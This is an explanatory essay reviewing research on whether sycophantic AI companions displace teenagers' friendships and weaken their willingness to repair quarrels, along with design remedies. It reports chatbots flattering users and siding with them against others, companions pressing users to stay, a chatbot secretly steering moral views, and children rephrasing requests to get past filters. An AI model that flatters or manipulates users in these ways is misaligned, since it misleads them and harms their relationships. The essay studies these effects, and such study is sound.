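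People in the neutral group felt more understood by the humans in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the agreeable group, the gap was only 0.13 points. Participants in that group had come to feel more understood by the chatbot, but not significantly less understood by other people. A statistical analysis linked the smaller gap to their lower satisfaction. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family.

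The finding on time compares one chatbot with another, so it shows that agreeableness did not reduce time with people over three weeks, but it does not show whether chatbots in general do. The finding on satisfaction supports premise 3 better, though still indirectly, because people can be slightly less satisfied with their friends without treating them differently. The effect could also be larger with real AI companions, because many of them remember what users tell them, while the chatbot in the trial forgot everything after each conversation.

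In the last study, 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6 per cent chose to keep using the agreeable one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than people who chose the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, report a related change in whom people prefer to confide in. In a 28-day trial, 981 participants talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day. Among those who discussed personal matters, the preference for discussing them with a human fell by 10.3 per cent, and the preference for AI rose by 11.6 per cent. Preferences hardly changed among those who discussed impersonal topics. Shi and colleagues argue that this shift often happens by accident, as when someone asks for help with an apology,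 mentions feeling guilty, gets a kind answer and remembers it the next time something goes wrong. They acknowledge that a stated preference may not match what people do.

None of these three trials included anyone under 18. The effects on teenagers could be smaller than on adults, because school keeps them in contact with their friends, or larger, because they are still forming their habits of confiding in people.

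### What teenagers and parents notice

Most of the evidence about minors comes from what they and their parents write. *What Parents Can See* compares 1,489 posts about AI companions from two Reddit communities for teenagers with 139 from six communities for parents. About 9 per cent of posts in each set mentioned AI replacing contact with people.

Teenagers and parents described different losses. The teenagers wrote about friends, parents and partners. One, in the researchers' paraphrase, wrote "I don't tell my parents or my friends anything, only ChatGPT". Another no longer dealt with real people, and a third felt they were competing with Character.AI for a girlfriend's attention. Parents worried mainly that their children would stop talking to them. One asked why a child would bring anything to a parent who might say no when a companion never would.

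The parents' worry matters for premise 4, since parents are one of the main alternatives to peers as a source of moral understanding. According to *Artificial Intelligence Connectedness*, 13.5 per cent of young internet users in China would rather confide in AI than in their parents. A father who never hears that his son shut a friend out of a game can't explain how the friend felt. A companion that replaces conversations with both peers and parents therefore does more damage than premise 3 alone would suggest.

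Parents also seem least likely to notice when teenagers use companions for emotional support or personal advice, the use that matters most here. Teenagers discussed it in 31 per cent of their posts, and parents in 19 per cent. Parents raised sexual or otherwise unsuitable content as a risk in 47 per cent of their posts, compared with 6 per cent for teenagers. *What Parents Can See* offers a plausible explanation. Parents can see late nights, and a sexual message stands out when they check the phone, but a complaint about a fight with a friend looks like any other chat.

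These figures can't show how common displacement is. Only 13 of the parents' posts mentioned it, the AI model that sorted the posts agreed only moderately with human coders on this category, and parents often post when something has gone wrong. The posts also offer little support for the hope that companions prepare teenagers for human contact, as only eight of the teenagers' 1,489 posts described practising social skills as a benefit.

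### Loneliness as cause and consequence

Many studies have found that people who use chatbots for company are lonelier or less happy than others. Chatbots may make people lonely, but lonely people may also be more likely to use them. Something else, such as moving to a new school, could cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 adult users of Character.AI for *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. Users who gave companionship as their main purpose reported lower well-being than other users. The difference was larger among those who told the chatbots more about themselves, but only on one of the two measures of companionship tested. Heavier use in general was associated with higher well-being.

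The researchers also analysed chats that 237 users donated. Conversations with a lot of disclosure often involved emotional distress, and 18 per cent involved suicidal thoughts. People may confide in a chatbot because they are already unhappy. Diyi Yang, who led the research, said that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI" (Stanford University, 2026). The survey can't establish that chatbots make people lonelier, because the researchers questioned each person only once.

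In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) used surveys to follow more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When people used chatbots more for company, they later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but greater use did not predict a further loss of connection. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* quotes the researchers' warning against strong conclusions, since their analyses were exploratory.

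A companion could relieve loneliness in the short term and increase it later. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that a conversation with a companion relieved loneliness about as well as one with another person. But loneliness is unpleasant, and that pushes people to ring someone. If a chatbot removes the feeling for an evening, it may also remove the push, and the person could be lonelier a few months later. Similarly, the discomfort of an unsettled quarrel may push the 13-year-old to settle it, and a chatbot may relieve that discomfort too. Nobody has tested this sequence from start to finish, however, and loneliness is a poor measure of peer conflict because a teenager can have plenty of company and still avoid every difficult conversation.

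### Young people with few friends to lose

An AI companion can't displace time with friends if a child has none. One teenager quoted in *What Parents Can See* considered an AI a close friend because it had been hard to make friends locally. A parent wrote that a five-year-old spoke more fluently with an AI than with other children. Without the chatbot, such children may have no one to talk to.

Young people without a strong in-person friendship are probably a small minority, since nearly all of those in Gallup's survey had one. But they may be especially drawn to companions. In a survey of Character.AI users, Zhang and colleagues found that adults with fewer people to confide in were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. Kim and colleagues found that adolescents who preferred the warmer chatbot reported poorer relationships with family and peers.

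If companions compensated for a lack of friends, having few friends should matter less to the well-being of people who use chatbots for company. Zhang and colleagues found that people with few confidants were worse off by about the same amount whether or not they used chatbots mainly for companionship. This is evidence against compensation, but it does not show that the chatbots harmed them. In their trial, Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the agreeable chatbot affected adults with weak social ties more than those with strong ones.

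For an isolated child, the main risk is that a companion removes the reason to look for a first friend. That would be hard to detect, because a survey would record no friends before the companion and none afterwards. A child who used the companion to get through a bad term, or to work out how to approach a classmate, might also report no friends in the first few months.

### A study that could settle it

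*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that long-term evidence on adolescents is still limited, and calls for studies that follow representative samples over time with suitable comparison groups. To test premise 3, such a study would also have to track participants' quarrels with peers.

Researchers could test for displacement among teenagers who already use companions, since giving companions to children who don't have them would be hard to justify. For a school term, one group would stop using chatbots for company, another would give up an equal amount of time on video apps, and a third would carry on as usual. If the first two groups both saw more of their friends, companions would be displacing time in the same way as any other screen use. If only the first group took more of their quarrels back to their friends, companions must have been displacing something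 other than time.

Every week, each teenager and a close friend would report separately on any disagreement between them and whether either had raised it again. The friend's account matters because a teenager who has discussed a quarrel only with a chatbot may sincerely believe it is over. Interviews at the beginning and end would test moral judgment, although one term may be too short for it to change. The researchers would also need to arrange other support for anyone who relied on a companion in a crisis.

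The study would need about 400 teenagers in each group, or 1,200 in all, to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.20 standard deviations, the size that Ibrahim and colleagues found for satisfaction. If about 4 per cent of teenagers discuss their feelings or problems with AI every day, as in the March survey, researchers would have to screen about 30,000 to find enough daily users, even if every one agreed to take part. A company that runs a popular chatbot could find them far more easily.

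## How agreeable advice affects quarrels with other people

A teenager who sees friends as often as before may still follow a chatbot's advice and leave a quarrel unresolved. This worry about direct influence does not depend on premise 3.

Suppose the 13-year-old is still angry about the secret, persuades everyone at their lunch table to stop sitting with the friend, and then asks a chatbot whether this was wrong. A sycophantic reply might read: "It makes sense that you needed some distance. She broke your trust, and you get to choose who you spend lunch with. Looking after yourself isn't mean." A balanced reply might read: "She shouldn't have told anyone, and you have every reason to be angry. But she is now eating alone in front of the whole year, and she may not know why. Have you told her what upset you?"

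Both replies sympathise with the 13-year-old. The sycophantic one says nothing plainly false and never says "you were right", but it leaves out what lunch is now like for the friend. This is typical of sycophantic replies. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, which describes research Cheng and colleagues published in *Science*, chatbots rarely told users they were right and tended to use neutral, academic-sounding language instead. Cheng and colleagues also analysed live conversations about quarrels and found that a sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person's point of view in fewer than one in ten messages.

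### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on three sets of prompts. The first set was 3,027 requests for advice that people had already answered on Reddit or in advice columns. The second was 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum about quarrels, and readers had sided against the writer in every one. The third was 6,560 statements about conduct that could do harm, such as a plan to paste a former supervisor's signature onto some work. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of the forum posts and endorsed the conduct in 47 per cent of the statements.

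The paper's best-known figure, that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than humans did, is a difference in percentage points. On the requests for advice, people approved of what the user had done or planned 39 per cent of the time and the models 86 per cent, according to *Are you the asshole?*, a news report. The gap is given as 48 points in the *Science* paper. On the forum posts, which the researchers chose so that the human figure was zero, the gap was 51 points. The average of the two gaps is about 49. On the requests for advice, the models approved more than twice as often as people did. Anyone who read "49% more often" as a relative increase would expect the models to approve about 58 per cent of the time, not 86.

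Cheng and colleagues based the 86 per cent figure only on replies that clearly approved or disapproved of what the user had done. For the typical model, these were replies to 885 of the 3,027 requests. In most of the others, the model was neutral or answered the question without judging the user's actions. The researchers found the same pattern when they counted in other ways. They ran the tests between March and August 2025 on models that companies have since replaced, but Klem and Peters found in 2026 that newer chatbots still often cleared both parties to a quarrel.

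Strangers on Reddit may be the wrong people to compare a chatbot with. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised this concern in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a July 2026 letter in *Science*. Meng writes that highly rated comments and expert answers may not reflect ordinary social life, where people flatter each other too (quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Simanaitis, 2026). In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, the researchers reply that they chose judges with no stake in the quarrel because many users treat a chatbot as a neutral outsider, and that they got similar results with paid online raters. They accept that they don't know how a chatbot compares with someone close to the user.

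A 13-year-old who didn't ask a chatbot about a quarrel would probably ask a loyal friend. If that friend would also say "she had it coming", the chatbot's agreement makes less difference than a comparison with strangers implies.

### Three experiments on willingness to repair

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on how such replies affect people, with a total of 2,405 American adults. In studies 2a and 2b, each participant imagined having written one of four forum posts about matters such as family or shared housing. Readers had blamed the writer of each post, while GPT-4o had not. Participants then read a reply that either approved of the writer's actions or agreed with the readers.

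In study 3, participants recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. Each quarrel had to resemble one of four examples, such as excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's conduct as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified.

Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they had been in the right and whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The researchers combined the last three ratings into a measure of willingness to repair. The table shows how the group that received sycophantic replies differed from the other group.

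| Study | Participants | Quarrel | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 804 | Imagined, with a warm or a machine-like reply | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| 2b | 801 | Imagined, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| 3 | 800 | The participant's own, in a live chat | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

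The points are easier to interpret than the percentages, which would be larger if the same scale ran from 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7. The effects were smallest for real quarrels, perhaps because people know much more about their own quarrels than about a stranger's and need a chatbot's opinion less. Study 3 is the best guide to ordinary life because it looked at real quarrels. Its estimated effect on willingness to repair is about half a point, give or take roughly a quarter of a point.

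Participants in the studies with imagined quarrels also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read a sycophantic one. Writing an apology is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, but nobody would receive the messages, so apologising had no consequences for the participants.

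Replies with the same content had no clearly different effect on either judgment whether they sounded like a close friend or a machine. A companion could therefore be as warm as its users like without making them less willing to apologise, provided it was honest about what they had done.

Participants in study 2b trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result for explicit warnings. Sycophantic replies had more influence on participants who considered their adviser objective, and Stanford University reports that people rated the sycophantic and the disapproving chatbots as equally objective. They also said they were 13 per cent more likely to return to the sycophantic one.

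### Approval compared with disapproval

Study 3 compared a sycophantic chatbot with a disapproving one, and had no group with a neutral chatbot or without a chatbot. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that when they tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval. But without such a group, it is unclear whether the half-point difference arose because the sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to repair the relationship or because the disapproving one made them more willing.

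Study 3 also does not show that the group less willing to apologise had worse judgment. The researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous disputes and instructed the disapproving chatbot to find fault whatever had happened. It would have told a woman who had left a violent cousin off a guest list that this was unjustified. Some of the extra willingness to apologise may therefore have been misplaced. Studies 2a and 2b avoid this problem because readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but those quarrels were imaginary.

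A footnote in the paper on the three-week trial reports a more suitable comparison. Ibrahim and colleagues, who include Cheng and Lee from the *Science* study, ran an additional experiment with 1,099 people, comparing a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. After a single conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more than users of the neutral one did, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective. The researchers had suspected that the sycophantic chatbot would make people think worse of the other person.

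This doesn't flatly contradict the *Science* paper, because the two studies measured different things. The 13-year-old could think no worse of the friend than before and still see no need to apologise for what happened at lunch. But Cheng and colleagues had suggested that sycophantic advice makes people less willing to repair a conflict because it focuses them on themselves rather than the other person. If that were the main reason, people in the later experiment should have become worse at taking the other person's perspective, but they did not.

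The later result also makes it more likely that the disapproving chatbot caused much of the difference in study 3. If so, frank advice may do more good than flattery does harm. Companies would still have a reason to make their chatbots franker, but there would be less reason to think that consulting an agreeable chatbot leaves a teenager worse off than consulting nobody.

### Decisions with money at stake

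Conlon and Schwardmann also criticise the *Science* study for not comparing people who used AI with people who did not. Their own March 2026 experiment included that comparison and measured what people chose as well as what they said. Each of 1,510 American adults made ten decisions from a set of 30, after saying which way they were leaning. They talked to an ordinary chatbot before some decisions, to a more sycophantic one before others, and to no chatbot before the rest.

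Several of the decisions were moral, and most of those involved real money. For instance, participants chose how much of $3 to give to a stranger, whether to cooperate with a partner who might not cooperate in return, and how much of a winner's prize to transfer to the loser. If agreeable advice strengthens people's existing views, those who lean in opposite directions should disagree more after talking to a chatbot.

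The ordinary chatbot brought people closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, although it gave 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The effect was about as large for moral decisions as for others. The more sycophantic chatbot removed nearly all of this benefit, but it did not push people further apart than they were with no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82 per cent of whom had predicted that the ordinary chatbot would drive people apart.

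The researchers' explanation is that users expect some flattery and allow for it, but still learn from the facts and objections the chatbot mentions. For example, someone inclined to keep all $3 may not have considered that the experimenter doubles whatever the stranger receives.

A chatbot has less to offer in a quarrel because it knows only what one side has told it. It can't reveal that the friend's mother had demanded to know the secret. It can suggest that the friend may have had such a reason, but a sycophantic chatbot seldom does. The participants in the experiment also had nothing to be ashamed of when they started. People in a quarrel may find flattery harder to discount, because doing so can mean admitting that they hurt someone. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the general claim that agreeable advice makes people more extreme, but weaker evidence about whether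 it makes them less likely to apologise.

### Whether the influence lasts

Cheng and colleagues measured effects right after people read the reply or finished the chat. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, waited two weeks. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong, with an average age of 23, to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a poorly performing relative. Each participant discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their mind, and four with one that avoided moral questions. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency about acts the participant had rated above 5 and for strictness about those rated below 5.

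When the chatbot argued for leniency, average ratings fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation and were 6.81 two weeks later, among the 47 people who returned. When it argued for strictness, they rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67, although this result comes from only 26 people. Ratings of the other acts hardly changed. The conversations had little consistent effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoer. Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing, which suggests they didn't notice the attempt to persuade them.

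Part of the change may have another explanation. The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and people who give an extreme rating tend to give a less extreme one when asked again, even if nobody has argued with them. The main comparison can't rule this out, because the acts in the control condition had average ratings near the middle to begin with. The researchers report that further analyses did rule it out.

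Even if the effect is real, it comes from persuasion rather than sycophancy, since the chatbot argued against what participants first said. Teng and colleagues provide some evidence that a chatbot's moral arguments can have a lasting influence, for better or worse. If a companion persuaded the 13-year-old that emptying the lunch table was cruel, that belief might last too.

### Habits that carry over to people

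A chatbot could also affect quarrels that the user never mentions to it, because habits formed with the chatbot could carry over to dealings with people. Gu and colleagues call this norm leakage. Besides the experiments on harsher judgments of a stranger's work, they cite a study of economic games with 4,171 participants, in which people who had played with uncooperative bots then cooperated less with humans. In another study, people became less willing to punish an unrelated human wrongdoer after an AI had treated them unfairly.

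Gu and colleagues suggest that sycophancy makes this carry-over worse. Someone who spends hours with a capable partner that hardly ever objects may come to find people's objections strange or irritating. On this view, when the friend admits to passing on the secret but says she deserves an apology too, the 13-year-old might treat this as an attack, being used to a companion that never asks for apologies.

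The evidence for this step is thin. The bots in those two studies cheated people or treated them unfairly, which is nearly the opposite of always agreeing with them. The study of economic games found that dealing with bots in general reduced empathic concern and perspective-taking, which is closer to the hypothesis. But none of these experiments compared a sycophantic chatbot with a franker one and then observed how people treated each other. Gu and colleagues call for studies that follow people's use of AI and their conduct over time. They consider evidence on children especially important because children are still learning politeness, turn-taking and reciprocity.

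### From adults of 38 to children of 13

The participants in the *Science* experiments were 38 years old on average, and none of the other studies of agreeable or persuasive chatbots recruited schoolchildren. The closest experiment with minors is Li and Tomasello's, in which four-year-olds showed better judgment when a hedgehog puppet disagreed with them than when it agreed. But that experiment also lacked a neutral group, and the children were not settling a quarrel of their own.

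The effect could be larger in adolescents, who have had less practice at working out the other person's side of a quarrel when a sycophantic reply leaves it out. Trust in the adviser also matters, since in study 2a sycophantic replies did more to convince participants with a positive attitude to AI that they were right. A child who thinks a computer has no reason to take sides might be especially easy to convince.

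Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who used AI less than once a week benefited less from the ordinary chatbot's advice, perhaps because they had not learned to allow for its flattery. If so, an 11-year-old who is new to ChatGPT would be at more risk than a 17-year-old who uses it every day, and some teenagers might be at less risk than their parents.

There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect. Cheng and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended much on participants' demographic characteristics, which is mildly reassuring, but they studied adults, so this is weak evidence about anyone younger. They also measured the effect before participants could hear from anyone else, whereas a 13-year-old will probably soon hear from the friend and from classmates.

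A chatbot may therefore sway a 13-year-old's judgment more than an adult's at first, but other people have more chances to correct the teenager's judgment. They have far fewer chances during the summer holidays, or if the friend has moved to another school and the two now only exchange messages.

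## Designing chatbots for young users

A company that wanted its chatbot to do less harm in the 13-year-old's quarrel could warn users that the chatbot flatters them, make it sound less like a friend, or change the advice it gives. The company could also limit how long users talk and what the chatbot remembers, and change how it responds when they leave. Changing the advice addresses the direct influence of what the chatbot says, and if the chatbot began to disagree with users, premise 2 would be less true. Most of the other measures concern premise 3, because they are meant to keep the chatbot from replacing friends.

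### Labels and warnings

A developer can add a warning label to a chatbot without changing the model, in the hope that users who know it flatters people will discount its praise. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* tested this in June 2026 with 2,610 adults. Each discussed a real quarrel for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's conduct as justified. One group saw no label, and the other three saw a banner above the chat throughout. The table shows how each of those three groups differed from the unlabeled group, in standard deviations.

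| Banner | Trust in the chatbot's morals | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This chatbot is AI, not human" | No reliable difference | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong" | −0.18 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| The same warning, plus a statement that this harms relationships and well-being | −0.16 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

Only the two differences in trust were statistically reliable. People who saw either explicit warning also thought the chatbot was less objective and were less inclined to use it again. But the warnings barely changed how well understood they felt by it or how sure they were that they were in the right, and did not make them more willing to repair the relationship. The experiment was large enough to rule out a benefit of more than about a fifth of a standard deviation.

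The researchers suggest that a warning makes people think about the chatbot, whereas flattery works by making them feel understood. People also tend to believe that others are more easily swayed than they themselves are. The 13-year-old could accept that the app flatters everyone and still think it was right about the friend.

The participants were adults, most of them between 25 and 44, so they may have learned nothing new from the plainest label, though a six-year-old might. Labels could also have a small effect on premise 3, since the explicit warnings made people slightly less keen to return. But the labels did not protect participants against bad advice.

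### A less human-like style

A developer can instead build the reminder into the way a chatbot talks. Kim and colleagues tested this with two conversations about a school project. The conversations were almost the same length and gave similar advice, so the experiment mainly compared a warm, personal style with a plain one that mentioned the chatbot's lack of feelings.

Among the 253 adolescents who chose a style or liked both equally, 67 per cent preferred the warm style, 14 per cent preferred the plain one, and 19 per cent had no preference. When parents chose for their child, 53 per cent preferred the warm style and 29 per cent the plain one. Many children would therefore get the warm version even if a company let parents decide.

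The adolescents who preferred the warm style were more anxious and stressed than those who preferred the plain one, and their parents rated their family relationships about half a standard deviation lower. Their peer relationships were poorer than those of adolescents who liked both styles, but not reliably poorer than those of the plain-style group. Only about 35 adolescents preferred the plain style, so comparisons with that group are rough. The comparisons also can't show whether unhappiness makes a warm chatbot attractive or something else explains both.

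Kim and colleagues conclude that a plainer style reduces closeness without making a chatbot seem less helpful, because the difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant. But the average helpfulness ratings were 4.29 for the warm style and 3.88 for the plain one, a wider gap than the statistically significant one for trust, so a plainer style may well make a chatbot seem less helpful.

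A plainer style could make a companion less likely to replace a friend. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) cites a four-week study in which adults who used a more personal chatbot increasingly saw it as a companion rather than a tool. Kim and colleagues did not test whether adolescents would return to their friends if their chatbot were plainer. Style matters less for direct influence, since a machine-like tone did not clearly weaken the effect of flattering advice in experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

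### Replies that bring in the other person

A more direct approach is to change what the chatbot says about a quarrel. It could describe how the friend might see things, or ask questions before giving an opinion, such as "What do you think lunch is like for her now?" The researchers who studied warning labels recommend both but tested neither. The live experiment by Cheng and colleagues included a disapproving chatbot, but it found fault whatever the user had done, so the results don't show whether either method would work.

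Neugnot-Cerioli describes the iRAISE Lab, a two-day workshop where company staff and child-development researchers wrote chatbot replies to a teenager who had fought with a jealous best friend. Two of the replies both advised the teenager to talk when both friends were calm, explain how the jealousy felt and set a boundary if it continued. One then suggested going to a trusted adult if the teenager got stuck. In the other, the chatbot claimed to have been through the same thing "at your age" and asked the teenager to report what the friend said so that they could plan the next message together.

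Participants thought the second reply was riskier, although both gave the same advice. The second reply gives the chatbot a continuing part in the friendship, with every message to the friend going through it first. Yet even the safer reply accepts the teenager's claim that the friend is jealous and controlling, and does not ask whether the friend would describe the fight differently. The exercise was designed to vary style, and a reply can do well on style and still leave out the friend's side.

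Some evidence from schools supports having chatbots ask questions. Neugnot-Cerioli cites a large experiment in high-school mathematics in which pupils practised with a chatbot based on GPT-4. Those with an ordinary version did better during practice but worse once they lost access to it. A version that gave hints largely avoided this. If moral reasoning works similarly, a chatbot that makes the 13-year-old work out the friend's view may teach more than one that supplies it. But a quarrel has no set answer on which to base hints. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026) also report in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, a review of 100 studies of AI and young people, that step-by-step help with writing made weaker pupils more reliant on AI.

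A simpler change is for the chatbot to suggest that the user talk to the person concerned. This addresses the version of premise 3 in which a teenager still sees friends but leaves quarrels unresolved. The suggestion takes one sentence and needn't sound cold, as both conversations that Kim and colleagues wrote include it. The warning-label experiment can't show whether it works, because the researchers told the chatbot not to suggest any action or message unless the user asked about one. Researchers could test it by giving two groups the same sympathetic chatbot, adding the suggestion for one group, and finding out a week later who had spoken to the other person. The trial would need to exclude cases of bullying, because going back to talk could expose a child to more of it. The same risk applies outside a trial, since a chatbot hears only one account and may not recognise bullying.

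### Limits on time, memory and role-play

Session limits and break reminders reduce the time a companion can take away from friends, but they would make little difference to the 13-year-old, who talked to the app for only half an hour. A better reason for them is that a safety rule may weaken after a teenager has been talking for hours. Saha and colleagues report that some systems lost earlier instructions as conversations grew longer. Companies asked Neugnot-Cerioli whether to cap the number of turns in a conversation. The question remains open, though a cap would matter less if chatbots had less emotional pull.

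Limits on a chatbot's memory are meant to reduce users' attachment to it. The American Institute for Boys and Men lists persistent memory among the features that make companions feel supportive but may crowd out practice with real relationships. Removing memory would not be enough, since in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the agreeable chatbot lowered users' social satisfaction even though it remembered nothing between conversations. Memory can also help. A chatbot that remembered a user's quarrel with someone could ask the following week whether the two had talked. Saha and colleagues mention letting users exclude certain topics from memory, which would preserve this use.

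Experts widely support limits on romantic role-play, mainly because of sexual content and the risk of dependence. Such limits might also stop a 16-year-old from substituting a chatbot for a first relationship, which would involve arguing and apologizing, but they do little to affect whether a 13-year-old makes up with a friend.

There is better evidence for making it easy to leave. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) notes that relationships with companions have no natural endpoint, and proposes that researchers test this as a possible cause of harm. Whether or not it is one, companies can stop pressing users to stay, as the wellness app in De Freitas and colleagues' goodbye test shows. Judging by their experiment with adults, this would directly save users little more than a minute per conversation, but it would also spare teenagers the suggestion that leaving hurts someone. Some may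 still feel guilty. Saha and colleagues describe a teenager who deleted Character.AI and then felt they had abandoned the characters.

### What OpenAI specifies for teenagers

OpenAI has published rules for how ChatGPT should treat users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out four commitments:

- put teenagers' safety first, even when this conflicts with other goals
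- encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help
- treat teenagers neither condescendingly nor as adults
- set clear expectations

Under OpenAI's rules for teenage users, ChatGPT should take extra care with subjects including self-harm, romantic or sexual role-play, disordered eating, dangerous activities and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. It also reminds users to take breaks during long sessions. When OpenAI published the rules, it was starting to predict users' ages, and said it would apply the teenage version whenever it was unsure.

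The commitment to offline relationships is relevant to premise 3 but vague. It could mean giving a teenager in crisis a helpline number, or asking the 13-year-old whether the friend has had a chance to explain. An ordinary quarrel is not among the subjects that require extra care. OpenAI has separately said that it intends to optimise replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does them no good. If it does so, that answers part of Perry's complaint about market incentives. OpenAI also offers outside developers teenage safety policies that makers of companion apps could adopt.

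Participants in the iRAISE Lab agreed on limits for under-18s that, like OpenAI's, rule out romantic role-play and call for strong handling of self-harm. Their limits add that a chatbot should not agree so systematically that it discourages self-reflection, encourage exclusivity, obscure the fact that it is not human, or use tricks to keep teenagers talking. It should also be cautious when it knows little about a situation, as is the case with nearly every quarrel a teenager brings to it. Participants did not agree on how much empathy a chatbot should express, or on whether the same standards should cover general-purpose chatbots that teenagers use in private.

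A similar disagreement arose at a Stanford workshop in November 2025 that included staff from OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Character.AI. *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026) reports that a central theme was that companions should help users practise for human relationships rather than replace those relationships. But participants were divided over how much emotional intimacy a companion should foster.

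OpenAI describes its principles as intended behaviour, and ChatGPT may not always follow them. In the closest independent test, by Mock and colleagues, chatbots given similar instructions failed less often but still failed many times. However, the test used the developer interface, and Klem and Peters found that models can behave quite differently in the public app. A direct test would give ChatGPT's teenage version both sides of the same quarrel and check whether it told each teenager that they had done nothing wrong.

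### Testing chatbots on simulated children

Researchers can't ethically give a vulnerable child a possibly harmful companion for a month to study the effects. In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to simulate the child instead. They tested six models as companions on 24 risks, from confusing a chatbot with a living thing to relying on it for decisions. For each risk, they created three users who were highly, moderately and slightly vulnerable. They simulated 30 days for every combination, or 12,960 days in total.

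Each day, one model proposes three events and the program selects one. The simulated user and the companion then exchange up to seven turns. Another model updates numbers representing aspects of the user's state of mind, such as loneliness or separation anxiety. The next day's conversation draws on these numbers and on memories of earlier conversations. A separate model, GPT-4.1, scores the companion's replies from 0 (high risk) to 4 (excellent). When GPT-4.1 finds a serious failure, it looks for an earlier reply that led to the failure and can lower the earlier day's score as well.

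Average scores were about 2.91 for users aged 3 to 6, 3.17 for both the 7 to 13 and 14 to 18 age groups, and 2.64 for users aged 19 to 29. Companions did worst at discouraging emotional dependence and undue trust in their authority. When adolescents tested the limits of intimacy, all six models handled the moderately vulnerable user worse than the highly vulnerable one. Clark, posing as a teenager, found a similar weakness in how chatbots handled less obvious dangers.

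Shen and colleagues mainly argue that short tests miss risks that build up. By day 30, between 38 and 56 per cent of trials, depending on the model, had an average score at least as high as on the first day. But this share would fall even if a model's behaviour never changed. If a trial starts with a perfect 4, one lower score keeps its average below 4 from then on. If scores varied from day to day with no overall decline, a large share of trials would still end below their starting point. The average score across trials on each day would be a better guide to whether companions get worse.

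Researchers can use a simulated child to put the same situation to every model and see what a companion says after three weeks of confidences. The simulation can't show how those weeks would affect a real child, because a language model generates the simulated user's reactions, including any increase in loneliness. Three experts checked GPT-4.1's scores on 100 episodes and largely agreed with them, but they didn't test whether the simulated child behaves like a real one. Saha and colleagues describe how a system for detecting sexual risk, trained on conversations in which adults posed as minors, performed poorly on young people's real Instagram messages.

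The simulation also provides little evidence about the 13-year-old's case. It presented the companion for ages 7 to 13 as a study helper called Tutor Book, and it didn't include a friend the child would see at school the next day. Researchers could add one, but that friend's willingness to forgive would be another model's prediction.

### Proposals without evidence

Researchers have not evaluated most ideas for protecting young users. Saha and colleagues counted 52 protective measures in the studies they reviewed. Researchers had only proposed 24, had designed or built 15, and had evaluated 13. Many of the evaluations measured technical performance, such as how accurately a system flagged a message, rather than whether the system protected anyone.

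For companions, the proposals include limiting the personal histories that characters invent, creating natural stopping points in conversations and encouraging users to reconnect with people. None of the studies evaluated these measures for long enough to show whether they reduce attachment or dependence. The studies also didn't test any safeguard after young users had had time to learn how to get around it, although children already rephrase requests to get past filters. The review covered eight computing venues, so it could have missed trials in medical or psychological journals.

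It also found no study that tried to protect young people by changing how a model is trained. In its words, "the community that studies children does not touch the model", while those who shape the models do not study children. This may be why there is so little evidence from young people on balanced replies to a quarrel, one of the most promising measures.

### When users prefer agreement

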